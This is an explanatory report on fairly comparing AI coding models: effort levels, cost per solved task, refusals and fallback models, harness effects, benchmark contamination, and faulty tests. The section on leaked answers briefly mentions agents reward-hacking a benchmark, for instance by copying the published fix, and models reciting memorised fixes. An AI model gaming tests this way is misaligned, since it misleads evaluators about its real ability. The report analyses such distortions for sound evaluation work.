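The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Sonnet 5.5, for example, does a different amount at a given level than Sonnet 5 did. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Opus 5.5 runs at medium by default, while Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 run at high, so a tester who leaves the setting alone would compare Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 at different levels. Most of the Opus 5.5 scores quoted for late 2026 come from max, three levels above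 its default, so someone who doesn't change the setting shouldn't expect them.

### When more effort lowers the score

In the newsletter Critical Insights' reading of Cognition's June 2026 chart for the hardest FrontierCode tasks, Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low reasoning effort to roughly 31% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5 to 6% at every setting. Opus 4.8 dipped slightly between xhigh, the second-highest level, and max. Its best score was 13.4%, which is higher than Fable 5's score at low effort but far below its score at max.

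Opus 5, released in July, also does worse at high effort on some benchmarks. Cheng-Yuan Lee, one of FrontierCode's developers, explained in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* that FrontierCode penalises unnecessary changes as well as faulty code, and that Opus 5 tends to rewrite code around the fix at higher effort. In Lee's example, Opus 5 solved a task at low effort by changing one character. At xhigh it also solved the task but reworked 34 lines of surrounding code, which the benchmark counts as an error.

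Cognition's announcement from that month, *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026), doesn't mention a drop. It puts Opus 5 close to Fable 5 on FrontierCode 1.1 at half the cost, and describes the model as preferring "targeted, in-place fixes over large refactors" when repairing bugs. That description fits Lee's low-effort example but is hard to reconcile with the xhigh one. Cognition also ranks each model by its best effort level, so the headline score leaves out any decline at other levels. This is fair to models that peak at different settings, but a buyer learns little from it about the setting they plan to use. It also gives every model several chances at a lucky score.

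Lee's explanation can't account for every drop, because Opus 5 also scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on the Coding Agent Index, which in July didn't yet include FrontierCode, and on Frontier-Bench v0.1, a set of command-line tasks. These drops were small and may be due to chance. Timeouts could also have lowered the index score, since they count as zero. Anthropic warns in its *Migration guide* that Opus 5 can overthink simpler tasks at max effort. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high effort because gains above that level are uneven.

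### Equal tokens, equal time or equal cost

If effort changes the score this much, a fair comparison has to hold something else constant, such as the number of tokens each model can use. But companies divide text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them. On the Coding Agent Index in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about 15% more. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra, and the tokens Astra saved were probably mostly cheap ones, such as repeated input, which OpenAI discounts by 90%.

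Comparing at equal time suits a developer who is waiting for the result. Artificial Analysis times the whole job, including the commands and tests the agent runs, so an agent can be slow even if its model is fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. Using this mode would improve Opus 5's position in a comparison at equal time and worsen it in one at equal cost, even though the model would write the same code.

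To compare models at equal cost, testers usually plot each model's score against its price per task at every effort level. A point is on the cost frontier if no other point scores at least as high for less money. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition places Opus 5.5 at the expensive end of the frontier, and Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's Luna and Sol models at the cheap end. A buyer with a fixed budget can pick the highest-scoring point within it, which may be an expensive model at low effort or a cheaper one at high effort.

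Prices per token are a poor guide to these costs. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder, although both had the same base price per token. Many developers also pay by subscription, so list prices overstate or understate what they spend.

### Cost per solved task

Failed attempts cost money too. The usual way to include them is

cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / pass rate

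A model that costs $3 per attempt and passes 60% of tasks costs $5 per solved task. If it cost $6 per attempt with the same pass rate, each solved task would cost $10.

The September tie between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on the Coding Agent Index is a real example of this. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra cost about 60% as much per task. The two also tied on the firm's general Intelligence Index, where Astra cost less than half as much per task ($3.26 versus $7.63). The table treats the Coding Agent Index score as a pass rate. Only Astra's cost per attempt is an exact published figure, and the others are calculated from Artificial Analysis's rounded percentages. The last column adds an illustrative $30 per attempt for a developer to check the result.

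| Model | Score | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task | With $30 of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | $7.09 | $11 | $60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | about $11.80 | $19 | $67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | about $10.10 | $17 | $67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | about $6.20 | $11 | $66 |

Fable 5.1 and Astra score the same, but Fable 5.1 costs about two thirds more per solved task. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same per solved task, although Astra scores seven points higher. If someone has to check every attempt, the model's price matters much less and its pass rate matters more. Astra then costs about $6 less per solved task than Sol, and Fable 5.1 costs only about an eighth more than Astra.

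Cost per solved task is most useful for comparing models with similar scores, like the ones here. A very cheap model that passes only the easiest tenth of the tasks can have the lowest cost per solved task in the table, but may still fail the rest however many times it retries.

### Refusals and stand-in models

Coding benchmarks include some security work, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Companies restrict this work because attackers could use the same skills, so safeguards may stop a capable model from finishing the task.

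On the Coding Agent Index, the scoring of a refusal depends on whether it comes from the model developer's filter or the model itself. If the filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times and scores it zero only if every rerun is blocked. If the model declines and the attempt ends, the attempt scores zero with no rerun. Some agents instead switch to another model, often a weaker one, and Artificial Analysis scores whatever that model produces. The "max with fallback" label on Fable 5.1's September row refers to this switching, so its score of 62 may include work by a different model.

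The distinction between filters and models can matter when a company changes its safeguards. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker filters than GPT-6 Astra but itself declines tasks that the older model's filters blocked. This changes little for users, but Artificial Analysis's rules allow up to ten retries when a filter blocks a task and none when the model declines it.

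Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that end in a block, which sets an upper limit on how much blocks can have lowered a model's score. A model that scores 60 with 2% of its attempts blocked would have scored at most 62 without the blocks. Blocks alone could therefore explain why it ranks below a model that scores 61 with no blocked attempts, but not why it ranks below one that scores 70.

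Fallbacks are harder to correct for, because the replacement model solves some of the tasks. In Anthropic's July runs of Frontier-Bench v0.1, Opus 5 scored 43.3% and Fable 5 scored 33.7%. When a safety filter stopped either model, Opus 4.8, which scored 21.1% on its own, took over. Anthropic expected the filters to trigger about 85% less often for Opus 5 than for Fable 5, so Opus 4.8 probably took over more of Fable 5's tasks. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Fable 5 were as good as Opus 5 and the flagged tasks were typical, Opus 4.8 would have had to take over more than 40% of Fable 5's attempts to lower its score that far.

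Safeguards can change a model's benchmark score without changing its programming skill. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Consider a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, ten of which Fable's filters block. Mythos solves 60 of the other 90 tasks and seven of those ten, so it scores 67%. Fable solves the same 60 and scores 60% if the blocked tasks count as zero, or 64% if a weaker model takes over and solves four of them.

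Whether to count refusals depends on what the score is for. Kan and colleagues publish two leaderboards for GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, one of them software engineering. The main leaderboard includes every task, and ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. The other leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes cause refusals. They think either can be called correct, because refusals make a model less useful in those fields but are weak evidence about its intelligence. The second leaderboard also gives partial credit for unfinished work, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

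A team that tests its clients' systems for weaknesses does the kind of work that was blocked, so the relevant score is Fable's 60% in the example. The 90 ordinary tasks, on which Fable and Mythos are equal, are a better guide for a team that builds online shops. That team should still try the model on its own code first, because filters also stop harmless work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Fable 5's users complained of frequent refusals and fallbacks on benign science questions.

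## How can a comparison isolate the model from everything around it?

Harnesses, effort settings and safeguards can each change a score by more than the few points that separate the top models. To compare the models themselves, a tester can run all of them in one minimal harness, run each in its maker's own harness, test every model in every harness, or look for the best result anyone can get from each model. These designs measure different things, and the same models can rank differently in each.

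### Splitting a score into parts

Statisticians write the score of model m in harness h as a sum:

score(m, h) = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here μ is the average over all models and harnesses. The model effect α_m is how far model m's average lies from μ, and the harness effect β_h is the same for harness h. The interaction γ_mh is the remaining difference specific to the pairing of m and h, and ε is noise from reruns and the choice of tasks.

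A harness can change scores a lot without distorting a comparison in which every model uses the same one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results on a reduced version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% and GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-agent, compared with 34% and 12% in a general-purpose harness. Both models dropped 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points in each harness.

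Interaction causes more trouble, because it changes the gap between the models. Two models from Liu and Han's table of 45 hard tasks show how. The numbers are tasks passed, averaged over two runs:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 | 23.7 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Average | 23.5 | 22.75 | 24.75 | 23.7 |

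DeepSeek and HY4 both average 23.7 tasks, so within this pair each has a model effect of zero. The harness effects are also small, with OpenCode raising the average by only about one task and mini-SWE-agent lowering it by about one. Without an interaction, each model would pass 24.75 tasks in OpenCode. DeepSeek passes 27 and HY4 passes 22.5, so the interaction is +2.25 for DeepSeek and −2.25 for HY4. The signs are reversed in mini-SWE-agent, and the interaction is zero in Claude Code.

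Any difference between these two models is therefore interaction or noise. Averaging over the harnesses doesn't settle which is better, because the average depends on which harnesses the tester picked. Without OpenCode, HY4 would lead by 2.25 tasks, and without mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek would lead by the same amount. If the interaction is real, which model is better depends on the harness it will run in.

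With only 45 tasks, it's hard to be sure this reversal is real. At the rates of disagreement in Liu and Han's data, a gap of 4.5 tasks between two models is only about one and a half standard errors. The evidence for the swing between the two harnesses is stronger. DeepSeek gained 14 points going from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode, while HY4 lost 6, and this 20-point swing is roughly three standard errors based on Liu and Han's intervals. But it is one of the largest of the 63 such swings in their table, so luck has probably enlarged it. In its second run, HY4 passed 24 tasks in each of the three harnesses. Using those runs alone, the lead still changes hands, but by three or four tasks each way.

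The result for Claude Opus 5.5 is much clearer. It averages 36.3 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode, which puts it 12.8, 12 and 11 tasks ahead of the best model from any other company. The size of the lead varies with the harness, but Opus 5.5 is ahead in all three, and 45 tasks are enough to establish a lead this large. Liu and Han included no GPT or Gemini model, so their results don't show how Opus 5.5 compares with its closest competitors.

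### One minimal harness for every model

When every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, the harness effect cancels, and the gap between models A and B is

(α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ah − γ_Bh) + noise

mini-SWE-agent is also so small that it contains few features that a company could have tuned for its own model, and anyone can read it and repeat the test. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed harness as a valid way to compare models, provided that readers treat the result as a ranking in that harness.

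A minimal harness doesn't reduce the interaction in the formula to zero, though. In the table above, mini-SWE-agent is the best harness for HY4 and the worst for DeepSeek. Performance in a bare harness may also depend on different abilities than performance in a fuller one. When Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, its pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by two or three points, well within chance, in Claude Code and OpenCode. This design also can't measure how much a model would gain from the file tools, helpers and long instructions in the product developers use.

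### Each model in its maker's own harness

Many customers buy a model and harness together, and a company that trained its model on its own tools can fairly object to a test that removes them. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which tests how agents cope when a project changes mid-job, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex app, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code app, all at the xhigh effort level.

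This design shows which product did better, but not why. The gap between GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code combines the effect of the model, the effect of the harness and the interaction between the two, and the scores alone can't separate them. Comparisons within one company isolate the model better, because both GPT models ran in the same app.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product beat METR's simpler harnesses, so the harness may account for only a small part of such gaps. But the paper covers only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which are both about a year old.

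For open-weight models, it is also unclear which harness counts as their own. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code. According to Liu and Han, its developer offers an official harness, ZCode, and advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code. Even if the full gain carried over to this leaderboard, it would close only about a tenth of the 23-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5.

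### Every model in every harness

A crossed design is the only one of the four that measures interaction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) crossed five models with three harnesses on 139 general-assistant questions that require web searches, calculations and file reading. One harness simply alternated between thinking and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before starting. Each combination was meant to try every question three times.

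Starace fitted the results with and without an interaction term, and the fit was significantly worse without it (p < 0.0001). On the harder questions, the best and worst harnesses were 6 points apart for GPT-5.5 and 28 points apart for Claude Opus 4.7. The 28-point gap excludes attempts that hit a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

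Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The results on the harder questions contradicted this, since Opus gained the most from the more structured harnesses. The questions aren't programming tasks, and the plain loop had somewhat different tools from the other two harnesses, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to software engineering.

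The interaction between model and harness can affect a model's robustness as well as its pass rate. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the projects' code without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables, swapping the branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. As mentioned earlier, these changes barely affected the ranking by pass rate. But when the models were ranked by how little their pass rates fell, the order changed with the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost only 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the most. MiniMax M2.5 showed the opposite pattern, losing 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode.

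Mahmud and colleagues ran every agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, which averaged out much of the variation between runs. But they used only 54 tasks, and three of them account for about two thirds of the biggest drop, 6.7 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. The exact robustness ranking could easily differ on other tasks, which is one more reason not to assume that a ranking from one harness holds in another.

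The main drawback of crossing models with harnesses is cost. Five models, five harnesses, 100 tasks and three runs make 7,500 attempts. At the $7 per attempt that GPT-6 Astra cost on the Coding Agent Index, that would be more than $50,000, compared with about $10,500 for a single harness. Some pairings also need an adapter to work, and a tester can mistake the effect of a bad adapter for an interaction between model and harness. The results also cover only the harnesses tested.

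### The best result anyone can get

The best available evidence of what a model can do is the highest score anyone has legitimately obtained with it, because a poor harness can hide a skill. Automated searches for better harnesses suggest that ordinary ones leave a good deal of a model's ability unused. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) evolved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2 using GPT-5.4, then tested other models in the same harness without changing it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen 3.6 Plus's by 6.3 points, and a small Gemini model's by 5.1 points.

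A ranking by best results can reflect how hard people tried with each model. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and less on the rest. Using the same optimised harness for every model doesn't make the comparison equal either. *MemoHarness* (2026) ran other models on Terminal-Bench in a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 53.0% to 58.3%, while GLM-5 rose from 50.0% to 73.3% and overtook it. A harness developed with Sonnet might have put Sonnet back in front.

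The gains may also be limited to the tasks used for tuning. *TransHarness* (2026) tested an earlier optimisation method, Meta-Harness, which raised scores on the tasks used to develop the harness but lowered them on DeepSWE. The best score from many attempts is also partly due to luck. Testers should therefore measure each model's best result on tasks that nobody used for tuning, and report how much effort went into tuning for each model.

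### Models trained inside one harness

Some interaction comes from training. Developers often train open-weight models on recordings of agents at work, and the recordings come from particular harnesses, most commonly OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four models trained this way on SWE-bench Verified, along with the two base models they started from. Most of the OpenHands scores are published figures, and the other three columns are the team's own runs:

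| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |

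The four trained models score within five points of each other in OpenHands, but the gaps are larger elsewhere. Nex-N1 leads SWE-Lego by 6.6 points in Claude Code and trails it by 22 in mini-SWE-agent. With 500 tasks, chance can't plausibly explain a reversal of that size, so this is much firmer evidence of interaction than the DeepSeek and HY4 example. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read the format of the model's tool calls, which left most of its attempts without a usable action.

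Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the variation to training, since the base models vary less. The base models do vary less in points, but they still vary by 14 and 21 points, and Qwen3-32B loses nearly three quarters of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. Training seems to have widened differences that were already there. The team suspects that models learn planning patterns specific to one harness. When two of the models wrote a plan first, their scores rose by about two points in Claude Code and OpenCode, a small part of what most of these models had lost.

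Models in other training experiments also did worse outside the harness they were trained or developed with. *CoTrace* (2026) reports a trained model that solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in the harness developed alongside it. The model ended 155 attempts without submitting a patch in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 64 in its own harness. *SKT* (2026) taught a small model to use written guides called skills. Training in a different harness from the one used in the test produced only 49 to 58% of the improvement that training in the same harness did. Agents in *Harness-S* (2026) scored lower in Claude Code and OpenClaw than in the harness they had trained in, but they still outscored agents trained by rival methods, so changing the harness can lower all the scores without changing the ranking.

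Training on several harnesses may help, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Nex-N1 was trained on a mix of many formats and still lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek also trained on varied tools and formats, and its paper *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the model as robust across eight configurations of six harness families. Liu and Han's results on easier tasks support that description, with less than two points between the harnesses, but the 14-point difference on their hard tasks fits it poorly.

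These trained models are small by current standards, and this evidence doesn't show that the best closed models are equally tied to one harness. Opus 5.5's steady results across Liu and Han's three harnesses suggest that it is less tied to one, at least for bug repair.

### Does a model have a score of its own?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. To test how much the harness matters, they took three models that stood within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and built three harnesses. The minimal one had no error recovery, the improved one shortened the history and retried failed tools, and the full one also checked its own work and could roll back mistakes. Each pairing ran twice on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

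| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model ranks first in one harness. The variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that for long tasks and similar frontier models, the harness often affects results more than the model does.

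The harness affects model rankings less than the ratio suggests. About 90% of the harness variance comes from all three models doing better with each upgrade, and that part cancels when the models share a harness. The interaction between model and harness is far smaller, though still about three times as large as the model effect. Where rankings reverse, the gaps between models are at most five points on 100 tasks, or about one standard error.

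The ratio also depends on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang and colleagues chose models that were nearly tied and designed their harnesses to differ. The same calculation gives the opposite result on Liu and Han's 45-task table, where the models range from a small open-weight one to Opus 5.5. There the variance between models is about twenty times the variance between harnesses.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, make the case that a model's own contribution can be estimated. They adapted a method from exam research that gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty. For an agent, they add the ability of the model, a_m, to the ability of the harness, b_h, and subtract the difficulty of the task, d_j:

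probability of success = σ(a_m + b_h − d_j)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula has no interaction term. Few agents appear on more than one leaderboard, but many models and harnesses do, so Ge and colleagues could combine results from four coding benchmarks. Their method predicted results for new pairings of model and harness more accurately than a simple average did, and they checked its estimates of model ability against results from a single fixed harness.

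On this scale, a harness can raise one model's success rate by more percentage points than another's without any interaction between harness and model. A harness that adds one unit raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. Some of the evidence that stronger models depend less on the harness may reflect these smaller gains near 100%. But a change of scale can't explain a reversal, such as the one between Nex-N1 and SWE-Lego.

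The two views conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of comparable ability, and a formula that predicts most pairings well can still get near-ties wrong. It is sensible to report a model effect for Opus 5.5 against the cheaper models in Liu and Han's table, because no harness there comes close to reversing it. But the 6.6-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was measured with a different harness for each model, so it is a gap between two combinations of model and harness until someone runs both models in both harnesses.

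### What a report has to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a "harness card" covering seven areas:

- Execution: the software environment, file and network access, and limits on time and steps.
- Tools: which tools the model has, how the harness describes them, and what the model sees when one fails.
- Context: how much text the model receives, and how the harness shortens, retrieves or stores older material.
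- Scheduling: when the agent retries, hands work to a helper, rolls back or stops.
- Observability: which logs the tester keeps, and whether others can use them to examine failures.
- Verification: which checks run before the agent submits its work.
- Governance: which actions need permission, and when a human has to approve one.

To interpret a score, readers need more than a card about the harness. They also need the exact model, its reasoning effort, the number of tasks and runs, the cost, the treatment of refusals and fallbacks, and any adapter between harness and benchmark. Results for each task would let them make paired comparisons. They need the harness's version number too, because popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. Liu and Han cite a study in which token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, without a significant gain in score.

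Disclosing that two scores came from different harnesses doesn't show how much of the gap the harnesses caused. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in each of two harnesses, with the tasks and limits held fixed. Liu and Han would also rerun each configuration. This is affordable with moderately priced models. Zhang and colleagues put the model usage for their nine pairings of model and harness at about $216.

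## Can leaked answers, faulty tests or cheating distort the ranking?

A tester can disclose every setting and still publish a misleading comparison, because the benchmark itself may be at fault. Some models may have met a task's solution in their training data, a problem known as contamination. The hidden tests may accept wrong code or reject right code. An agent may also reward-hack its way to a pass, for instance by copying the published fix. All of these change scores, but whether they change a comparison depends on which models gain:

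measured gap = true gap + (A's unearned points − B's unearned points)

If leaked answers add five points to each of two models' scores, the gap between them stays the same, but if they add eight points to one and two to the other, they shift the gap by six points. A fault that affects every model equally can still hide differences. If every model fails the same 30% of tasks because the tests are broken, or passes that 30% from memory, the models can differ only on the other 70%, and a ten-point gap shrinks to about seven.

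### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the tests and a search for contamination, done to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of the audited tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description. In total, about 82 tasks were faulty, or 16% of the whole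 benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, so the true share may be higher.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could adapt its questions to the replies, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recited the fix's new rule for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

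Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that didn't remember it could write a correct fix and still fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

Newer models solve even more of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered faulty. In the offline runs by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code failed only about 34 of the 492 usable tasks, so it must have passed at least 40 of the 82 faulty ones. It couldn't look anything up, so either it remembered details, it guessed what the tests checked for, or the engineers were too pessimistic about the tasks. The pass rate doesn't show which explanation is correct.

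Whether contamination favours one company is less clear. OpenAI found it in models from all three developers, but gives examples rather than a rate for each model and acknowledges that the three models probably differed in capability. Contamination is a good reason to distrust a gap of a few points on SWE-bench Verified, but its presence isn't evidence that Anthropic's or OpenAI's models rank where they do because of it.

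OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had a competitive reason to drop a test on which Anthropic's models were scoring higher by June, but Epoch AI, which sells no models, labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### New, fresh and private tasks

One way to avoid contamination is to write new tasks. The company Datacurve did this with DeepSWE, which has 113 problems in five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that human experts vetted the problems and that the instructions are brief, leaving many acceptable solutions. Expert work is expensive, so such task sets tend to be small. At a pass rate of 70%, one run on 113 tasks has a standard error of about four percentage points. New tasks can also become contaminated once people publish and discuss them. Artificial Analysis added DeepSWE to its coding index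 in June 2026 and replaced it in October.

SWE-rebench instead collects recent repairs from public projects every month and lets readers choose the period. Its February 2026 set has 57 problems from 46 projects. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%, and the open-weight GLM-5 scored 62.8%. The gap between first and tenth place was 5.3 points, or about three problems.

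GLM-5 didn't fall far behind on fresh tasks, but this is only weak evidence that its standing on older benchmarks didn't come from leaked answers. With 57 tasks, a true gap of ten points could easily go undetected. The leaderboard's margins of error, 0.7 points for Opus 4.6 and 1.9 for GPT-5.2, are too narrow to account for chance in which tasks were selected. With that included, the standard error is about six points.

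Tasks also stop being fresh when newer models come out. SWE-rebench flags a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model. That rule covers GPT-5.4's result on all 57 February tasks, because the model is dated 5 March. The rule is cautious, since developers usually stop collecting training data well before a release. Readers can't compare many older models with newer ones on the February tasks, because 63 of the leaderboard's 97 rows, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, have no score for them.

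Private tasks stay out of training data for longer, provided nobody leaks them. But Cognition hasn't released the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Readers have to trust Cognition, which has its own model in the ranking, though only in sixth place. The answers may also be online even if the tasks are private, because the tasks come from open-source projects. Agents have internet access in Artificial Analysis's runs, so somebody still has to check whether they looked up the answers.

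### Tests that accept wrong code

Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, has a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. In one SWE-bench task, the agent must make this function handle missing data. The tests cover only a case where x and y both have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the resulting lengths differed. The patch passed the tests but would fail for a user whose data had a missing value only in x.

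In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched the December 2024 leaderboard for wrong patches that had passed the tests. They had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran these on the human fix and on every patch that had passed. When a patch behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers examined it. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had too few tests, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. Errors in the program that reads the test results had also let through 79 wrong patches. Allowing for overlap, 169 wrong patches had passed.

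Correcting the weak tests changed 11 of 45 ranks. Amazon's agent had been first with 55.0% and devlo second with 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% after Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three. The top 14 entries all lost between 0.6 and 1.4 points, so the weak tests had raised their scores by nearly the same amount. The order changed because many entries were less than a point apart to begin with, and a five-point lead would have survived.

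The method can only find weak tests for tasks that some agent has passed, and the agents of 2024 are far behind today's. Stronger agents write fewer wrong patches, so weak tests probably inflate their scores less. If so, the gap between the leaders and the rest is larger than it looks.

### Tests that reject right code

An agent can do exactly what a SWE-bench issue asks and still fail the hidden tests. One task involves Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes and includes a tool for drawing diagrams of code. The issue asks for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so an agent that gives its function another name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three bugs at once. The issue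 describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February, has the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined each flagged task in its codebase, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some of the faults help the models. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers said the main problem was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass.

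Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* how 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the benchmark's suspect tasks. The revised version drops 89 tasks and repairs 391, which together make up 66% of the original set. This share is more than twice OpenAI's estimate because it includes small repairs. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading programs or the software environment, and in another 119 it was to tell the agent about a requirement that the tests had always enforced. When reviewers rewrote a suspect task's instructions, another engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone and pass the tests.

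These are some of the results on the 642 remaining tasks, with network access blocked, and on a subset of 51 hard ones:

| Model | Harness, effort | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code, xhigh | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code, high | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | mini-SWE-agent, max | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex, high | 96.9% | 90.2% |
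| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | mini-SWE-agent, max | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, xhigh | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent, high | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent, high | 87.2% | 52.9% |

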